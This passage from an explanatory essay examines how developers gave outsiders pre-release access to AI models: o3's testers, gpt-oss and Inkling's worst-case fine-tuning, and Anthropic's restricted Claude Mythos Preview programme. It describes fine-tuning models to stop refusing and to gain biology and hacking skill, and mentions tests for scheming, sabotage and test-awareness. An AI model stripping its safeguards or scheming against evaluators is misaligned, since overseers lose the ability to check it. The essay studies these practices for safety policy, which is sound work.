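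AI Sweden gave its testers the weights, the deepest access possible. The testers could have trained GPT-SW3 to write extremist propaganda, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute had done with GPT-2. Full weights are also the riskiest form of early access, as the LLaMA leak showed. For most questions about o3, a tester needed much less. OpenAI advises evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards or its performance against other models, and measuring the first two requires different kinds of access.

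### Time limits and publication terms

A short test tends to understate what a model can do. Any dangerous ability it reveals is real, but testers may run out of time before they find others. METR's figures for o3 are therefore best read as a minimum.

To see how much time could matter, suppose testers have an even chance of finding a certain danger within 60 days, about how long it reportedly took to find the dangers of GPT-4, and the same chance of finding it on each day they are still looking. They have a 16 per cent chance of finding it within 15 days and an 88 per cent chance within six months. Better tools would raise the 15-day figure, and OpenAI's point about automation is fair to that extent, but automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

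The public also learns only what testers are allowed to publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside OpenAI. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks people not to call this work an audit, partly because nobody formally expected it to influence the decision to release the model.

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers may publish research if OpenAI first approves it in writing. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. Under one extract, anything a tester produces with a non-public version of a model is confidential, including work on snapshots. Findings about an early checkpoint could therefore remain secret after the final model comes out, although most confidentiality duties end after two years under another extract.

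OpenAI has approved some unflattering reports, including Apollo's on o1, and METR could say publicly that its time with o3 was short. But readers cannot know how many findings OpenAI did not approve for publication. If a tester publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing or could not get permission.

### Who chooses the testers

A developer that chooses its own testers can choose friendly ones. It can also influence them unintentionally, because a tester that embarrasses the company may worry about losing access to the next model. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models. It says that this compensation never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it.

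The results for o3 count against the cruder version of this charge. METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs specialize in finding faults, and OpenAI published several that they found. GPT-SW3 is a better example of the problem. AI Sweden invited people who wanted to build things with a Nordic model, so it got a group that was likely to be grateful, though it probably did not intend this. OpenAI had also picked GPT-2's four university partners itself, though some of their findings were unwelcome.

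In the early 2020s, researchers at Stanford University proposed that an independent board should decide which researchers get early access. A board could admit a critic whom the developer would rather avoid, and could insist that somebody study misuse. The proposal would have suited GPT-SW3, whose developers had months to spare and already reviewed every application. It would have been harder to fit into the testing of o3, because a board could easily spend 15 days just reading proposals. A board could approve testers in advance, but the developer would still control how long they had for testing and what they could see, unless it gave up those powers too.

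### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

Government institutes are harder to accuse of being too friendly to developers, since they do not depend on them for money. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both also had early access to o3. The American institute tested o3's abilities in biology and hacking. The British institute tested those as well as chemical weapons and autonomy, and examined an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI was still working with both in November 2025, and by then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

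These institutes still depend on developers for access. At the time of the Financial Times report, companies had made only voluntary commitments to the American and British authorities. The Decoder expected European rules to require providers to evaluate their most powerful models later that year, but requiring a company to test its own model does not by itself give outsiders access. In September 2026, Google was still offering the United States government early access to Gemini 4 Argon voluntarily.

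That month, Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could fix one of the main weaknesses in the testing of o3. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances, and testing during development may be necessary. Embedded evaluators could start months before launch and study a model's internals without the weights leaving the company, which avoids the risk of leaks that came with GPT-SW3 and LLaMA.

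Embedded evaluators would see more secrets than METR did, so a company would have more reason to control what they publish. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, they would need the company's written approval to reveal anything about a model still in training. At the start of October 2026, the two pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. A critical report on an unreleased model that the evaluators could publish without the company's permission would be good early evidence that the pledges had changed something.

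## gpt-oss and Inkling

OpenAI kept o3's weights private, so it could still correct the model after launch. It could not do that with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, did much the same with its model Inkling in July 2026. In both cases, a few outside specialists tested the model or reviewed the company's methods, and the company then released the weights to everyone at once. Neither company first gave the model to a limited group of users for weeks or months, as AI Sweden had done with GPT-SW3.

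### Two postponements

OpenAI first planned to release gpt-oss by the end of June 2025. That month, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it for a reason unrelated to safety. The research team had made "unexpected and quite amazing" progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*.

Altman postponed the model again in July, about a week before the new launch date. This time he wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, likewise said, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire it as it does its hosted models. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that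 OpenAI had set no new date.

The wait lasted less than four weeks, until 5 August, when OpenAI published two versions, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one runs on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Hardware costs keep many people from running the largest open models, but these two need less hardware, so cost was little protection here.

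OpenAI also gave up little commercially. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that the company was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model, in hosted form only.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, argues that the harm of an open-weight model should be estimated after its weights have been altered, because a determined attacker will alter them before using the model. Developers had usually counted how often the unaltered model refused dangerous requests. The researchers instead altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves and measured the result.

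OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI used its own best methods to simulate the attacker, so few real attackers could have done better in August 2025.

OpenAI produced three kinds of altered gpt-oss model. One almost never refused harmful requests and kept its general abilities. Another had extra training in biology and web search, and a third in hacking. OpenAI kept all of them private. It did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there and a little more training seemed unlikely to reach it.

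OpenAI uses the label "High" for the capability level at which it withholds a model or adds safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High, so it compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. If the altered model was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. This inference depends on the earlier judgement of o3 being correct.

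Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not give these models the same extra training or tools, so the comparison understates what the models could do with them and overstates the risk gpt-oss would add.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's four main biology tests compared models with people with doctorates in relevant fields. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that would hold back someone trying to make a weapon.

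| Test | What it measured | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | The released model refused and scored about 0; the altered one beat the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | All models fell between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
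| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | All models scored lower |

The first row shows why counting refusals can mislead. A tester who only questioned the released model would have recorded almost no ability in a subject where the model could outscore experts.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. The paper used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which used the final version, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model scored on average about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

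The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but at least one other came close on most tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available.

Part of this conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, but OpenAI ran its own comparison and found the new models competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen during testing only because other companies had released competitive models.

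For hacking, the researchers used puzzles in which a model must break into flawed software to recover hidden text. They trained the altered model on 264 of these and tested it on a separate set at professional level, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. The extra training helped little because gpt-oss hadn't refused such tasks before and seldom found anything useful on the web.

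In five harder exercises, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI's paper implies that some succeeded with hints, but its model card says that none could.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release it.

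### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its methods. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and then had an hour of questions and answers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of these, while the table in METR's review (2025) lists eight. The advice improved the evidence. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not online, so that a model could not have seen the answers in training.

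The review was deliberately narrow. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Before METR published its account in October, OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

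METR's most important unmet request was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

This gap matters a good deal for gpt-oss because, according to METR, o3 was already above the expert baseline on all but one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, ProtocolQA. Since so much depends on that test, readers need to know what score on it would have stopped the release. Writing thresholds down in advance would be an improvement on GPT-2, when OpenAI never said what result would rule out release, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that such thresholds exist.

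Everyone else saw the evidence too late to affect the decision to release gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is dated 5 August, the day the weights came out. If a critic had found a serious mistake in the paper the next day, the finding could have helped the next developer, but no one could have recalled the gpt-oss weights.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's full weights on 15 July 2026. The model takes in text, images and sound and produces text. The company intends it as a base for other organisations to adapt to their own work, and sells a service called Tinker for adapting it. Customers own the adapted model, and The Next Web (2026) noted that they also carry the safety risk.

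Thinking Machines did not present Inkling as a frontier model, and Willison quotes its statement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* reports that Inkling got 29.7 per cent right without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The open-weight GLM 5.2 got 40.1 per cent and the closed Claude Fable 5 got 53.3. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company also used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training.

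Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling and a lighter version, Inkling-Small. Its own staff first looked at three things: knowledge and practical ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, responses to a broad range of harmful requests, and responses to harmful prompts mixed with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then had early access:

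- Scale AI looked for general misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

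None of them found an ability that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models, and those that examined safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The second finding is less reassuring, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Thinking Machines acknowledges this and did adversarial fine-tuning too. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests for dangerous fields. These versions gave no new help and stayed comparable to existing open models.

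As described, this test was narrower than OpenAI's. It measured what Inkling can already do once it stops refusing. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking, which shows what a capable attacker might add. Thinking Machines does not report such a step. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close any result was. It was still unusual for a developer to report any adversarial fine-tuning before an open release. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, considers full access to a model important for estimating worst-case harm.

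From this, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. The conclusion is plausible because Inkling was far behind several models that anyone could already download. But OpenAI had also pointed out that gpt-oss was text-only, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the work is visual. Inkling can interpret images, so this limit does not apply to it. Thinking Machines says it considered whether image input made harmful abilities easier to use, but does not report a separate result.

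Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small's weights for testing until 30 July, the release date given in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Like Meta's delay of one Llama 2 model, this delay probably prevented little harm because a larger model was already public.

### The Thinking Machines ladder

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which appeared after both releases, also describes how Thinking Machines might release more dangerous models. The developer would widen access in steps, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. This is close to Pineau's principle, but Thinking Machines also wants evidence about the world the model will enter, above all whether defenders are ready for it.

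| Step | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Defenders get early hosted access | To find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same help |
| Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model | To build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers can inspect it in full | To study how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become |
| The public gets monitored access | To see how people misuse it while the developer can still step in |
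| Anyone can download the weights, if the evidence allows | To let people own, study and adapt the model freely |

The company's example of the first step is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its example of the second is the work of the winners of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. A model does not move on to the later steps automatically and may never reach the last one.

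The ladder suits a case Pineau's remark did not cover, where the developer already knows the harm is large. The early steps would help defenders make repairs, so a model held back today could become safe enough to open later.

An important part of the plan is hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines says captures most of the benefits of openness while the developer keeps control of the weights. The company also admits that this access allows more serious misuse than prompting alone. It sells this service, which is a reason to check its claim about benefits against the needs of users such as a hospital that cannot let patient data leave its own machines.

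Researchers fully inspect the model before the public gets access, and the safety of this step depends on where they do it. If they receive a copy of the weights, the step repeats the arrangement from which LLaMA leaked. They could instead work on the developer's servers, but *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not specify where the inspection should happen.

Thinking Machines calls the ladder a high-level framework and lists what it has yet to settle:

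- what evidence should justify moving up a step;
- how uncertainty should affect the decision;
- which changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt progress;
- how to measure whether defenders are ready.

The ladder has no criteria for deciding when a model is ready for the next step. Suppose that defenders have repaired 90 per cent of the flaws that a model can find in widely used software. One developer might consider that enough, while another might worry that the remaining 10 per cent are in hospitals and water systems that are rarely updated. Both could follow the ladder faithfully and reach opposite decisions. It also sets no length for any step, though Thinking Machines warns that slow steps would leave defenders learning about a model that others had already overtaken. The company has promised a fuller framework with access criteria and conditions for stopping.

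Inkling's release did not test any of this, because Thinking Machines skipped the intermediate stages and released the weights openly. It had judged the model by marginal risk and found it no more dangerous than models already in circulation. No defenders got early access, and the public had the weights on the same day that customers could first fine-tune Inkling through Tinker.

### What a test before release can miss

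A worst-case study tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people can keep using the released weights as tools improve. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was often because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned a promising approach too soon. Better software for running the model could correct some of these errors without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues used simple software and cite earlier work in which more elaborate set-ups did better. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

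More attempts can have a similar effect. A hypothetical model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have an 11 per cent chance of solving it within 12 attempts and a 97 per cent chance within 367. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought that so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible for a well-resourced one working out of sight, for example by searching published code for flaws.

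Future attackers may also have better training data. OpenAI's was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker might add back the biological material that OpenAI removed before training, though this may add little. OpenAI cut some of its biology data by about half, and gpt-oss still did as well on biology as expected from its general ability. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering substantially reduced such knowledge, so the result may depend on how a developer filters the data.

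OpenAI's assumptions about attackers left out some realistic routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would intend no harm, but people who could never have afforded the training could use the retrained model. A reviewer also suggested estimating what someone could do by using closed models and switching to an open one whenever they refused. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models already answered most of the harmless questions used as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little.

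Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* concedes that work of this kind leaves the relation between an attacker's resources and the risk "poorly understood". The company is offering up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on this and related problems. One of these problems is whether a model that learns planning, tool use and a technical subject separately could combine them into dangerous behaviour that nobody had trained or tested.

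Harms outside the tested fields are even harder to anticipate. OpenAI's worst-case study covered biology and hacking, so it could not have revealed a new kind of fraud. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Testing those models only for help with weapons would have missed this harm.

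If OpenAI had first offered gpt-oss only through hosted access, it might have discovered some unexpected uses while it could still act on them. By March 2026, people were downloading the larger version more than 3 million times a month from one site, according to Casper and colleagues, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. Thousands of open-weight language models now have versions altered to remove their safeguards, and researchers have found some built for malicious tasks. The findings about altered and malicious models cover open models in general and do not establish how much harm gpt-oss or Inkling has done. A low number of reported incidents would not establish that either, since the developers have no logs to search.

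Better tools may make gpt-oss more capable than it was in 2025, but the harm it adds will probably shrink as stronger open models appear.

### Open models behind the frontier

Both companies' decisions were easier because stronger models already existed. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and objected to what it saw as a growing consensus that only such models should be open. If developers may publish weights only when comparable open weights already exist, no developer who follows the rule can be the first to release a more capable open model. Progress in open models then depends on developers who break the rule, and each advance they publish allows everyone else to release comparable models.

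Because small increases can add up, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to also consider a model's absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace. If that happened, showing that a model adds little to what is already public would be a poor reason to release it. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and Axios reported in July 2026 that the company was already training more powerful successors to Inkling.

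## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview mainly to let others prepare for similar models. OpenAI, Meta and AI Sweden had restricted theirs mostly to learn what harm the models might do. Anthropic thought it already knew the main danger, which was that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. It gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar help. Thinking Machines later used this programme, Project Glasswing, as its example of the first step on its ladder.

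### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in these three examples before Anthropic described them.

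Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, other companies would reach the same abilities just by building better programming models, and withholding this one could only delay wider access to them.

Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them used the model through hosted access to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

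Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It hoped to offer models of the same class later, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm.

### The comparison with disclosing a flaw

Security researchers who report a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Glasswing applied this practice to the tool that finds the flaws, an approach OpenAI had suggested to the NTIA in 2024.

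Anthropic also followed the custom for individual flaws. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's description. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash.

The comparison is weaker on deadlines. When a researcher reports a single flaw, the planned publication date puts pressure on the developer to write the one patch needed. A model can keep finding flaws indefinitely, and developers keep writing new software that contains more of them. Anthropic set no date for wider access and no number of repairs that had to come first. It made wider access depend on its own safeguards, so the programme could end before the software was ready or continue long after.

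### Flaws found, reported and patched

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. According to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were this severe. Outsiders could not check the overall figure, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

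It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers high- and critical-severity flaws unless otherwise noted.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and high or critical | 1,094 |
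| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The middle rows are more reliable than the model's own count because six independent security firms did most of the checking. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but in more than a quarter of the checked cases it overestimated the severity of a real flaw. The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported unchecked at the maintainers' request, and only Claude had judged how severe those were.

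Maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Organisations with paid staff did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That figure includes flaws of every severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. It still suggests that open-source projects were held back more by a shortage of people to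 make repairs than by a shortage of powerful models.

Anthropic learned from Glasswing that the slow part of security work was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. This lesson was more about the world the model would enter than about the model itself. In June, Anthropic said it would move its support towards the steps that follow discovery.

### Independent tests

UK AISI tested the model's ability to carry out attacks, which is separate from the number of flaws it finds. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an improvement on earlier models, mainly in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step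 attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

On simpler, separate tasks, Mythos Preview scored over 85 per cent, but UC Today reported that several other leading models did about as well. Mythos Preview was better at linking many steps into a complete attack. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concluded that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself.

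In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, equalling Mythos Preview's result from April. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models on "The Last Ones". If they were equally good, a split of their nine successes at least this favourable to Mythos Preview would happen by chance almost one time in five.

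These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. They also indicate that its lead over other closed models was short.

### How long the head start lasts

The partners' head start runs from when they got the model until attackers can use a comparable one. Nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model, so the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of how long the head start lasts.

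In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months in overall abilities, while the American institute CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind.

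The estimate also depends on when the lag starts. Developers and testers usually count from a model's release, but Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and did not announce Mythos Preview until April. The table shows when comparable open weights would be expected under each starting point, and how much time this would leave a partner that got access on 7 April. It assumes mid-February because Anthropic has given only the month.

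| Lag | Counted from 7 April | Counted from mid-February |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early August (4 months) | Mid-June (about 2 months) |
| 7 months | Early November (7 months) | Mid-September (about 5 months) |
| 8 months | Early December (8 months) | Mid-October (about 6 months) |

The first partners could therefore expect a head start of two to eight months, and organisations that joined in June about two months less. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models 6 to 12 months after 2 June, which is longer than most estimates in the table.

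A few months is enough to fix one flaw. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If users then have 45 days to install the patch, a flaw reported on 7 April would be safe to publish by 5 June.

The head start is too short for the whole backlog. Anthropic estimated, from the share of checked flaws that proved serious, that the model had already found almost 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Anthropic says only that the scanning had taken a few months. If reporting the first 530 flaws took three months, reporting all 3,900 at that pace would take about 22 months, and maintainers would still have to patch them. More staff and better tools could speed this up considerably, and defenders can start with the most dangerous flaws. Even so, the first results give little reason to think that one head start would be long enough to repair most open-source software.

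### Why test scores are a rough guide

Estimates of the lag vary widely with the test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. But two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An open model could also match Mythos Preview at finding individual flaws but be much worse at combining them into an attack, or the reverse.

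A closed model can also improve after its first test, as Mythos Preview did across two versions between April and May. An open model that matches the April result may still be behind the model that defenders are using.

Withholding a model may lengthen the lag before open models match it. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If distillation helps open models catch up, they should take longer to match a model that only about 50 vetted organisations can use. A lag measured on models that anyone could buy would then underestimate the lag for Mythos Preview.

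However, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are cheap to run. An attacker might prefer a slightly weaker model that it can run thousands of times without anyone watching. The head start against that attacker would end before open models' scores caught up.

### From fifty partners to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

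In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with safeguards against misuse. A United States government order soon took Fable 5 offline for a time. The safeguards may have been almost finished on 2 June, but an organisation that joined that day had at most a week with the model before the public got one of the same class. The first partners had about nine weeks after the model was first announced, and many had already used it for several weeks before that.

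In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the episode as a four-month delay in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards. He said that releasing them at once would have been more profitable, and that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In return, many companies secured their systems before models with such abilities became widely available.

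Caution probably delayed the release by at most four months, since Anthropic would normally have needed some of that time anyway to test the model and prepare it for customers. The gain in security is also hard to measure. Mozilla's repairs are good evidence of a gain, but the 75 open-source patches suggest that much of the shared software was still exposed shortly before Fable 5 came out.

On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, making permanent what had been a temporary difference in access between users. Those who qualify can use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking tasks, while the public gets stricter safeguards.

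### Large firms and publicity

Glasswing gave some very large companies a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a later, related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who said the laws Amodei was proposing would let established companies write the rules and keep others out.

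Anthropic argues in its defence that repairs to widely used software protect everyone who depends on it, including small businesses outside Glasswing. This is a good reason to begin with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but the argument is weaker for a company whose own software no partner maintains. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. At the time, it had admitted about 200 organisations, or one for every thousand if the total was 200,000.

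Others suspected that the alarm was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but both models could be dangerous. Unlike the critics of GPT-2, the sceptics in 2026 also had to explain decades-old flaws that maintainers had confirmed and patched. GPT-5.5 did weaken the case for continuing to withhold Mythos Preview, because releasing a second model with similar abilities would add less risk.

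Anthropic also gained customers and attention from the programme. But a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to sell its best model to so few people for months. This makes Amodei's account of what Anthropic gave up believable, although the size of the lost lead is his own estimate.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI's risks depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He rejects a complete halt but wants AI development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

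The pause lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The classifiers did not yet meet the standard Anthropic wants for stronger models, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

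In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest part of training, from November to January, Scripps News reported. It wanted the six weeks to better protect the weights against theft and to move technical staff to safety work. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Some coverage merged the two decisions, but only the first restricts access to finished models.

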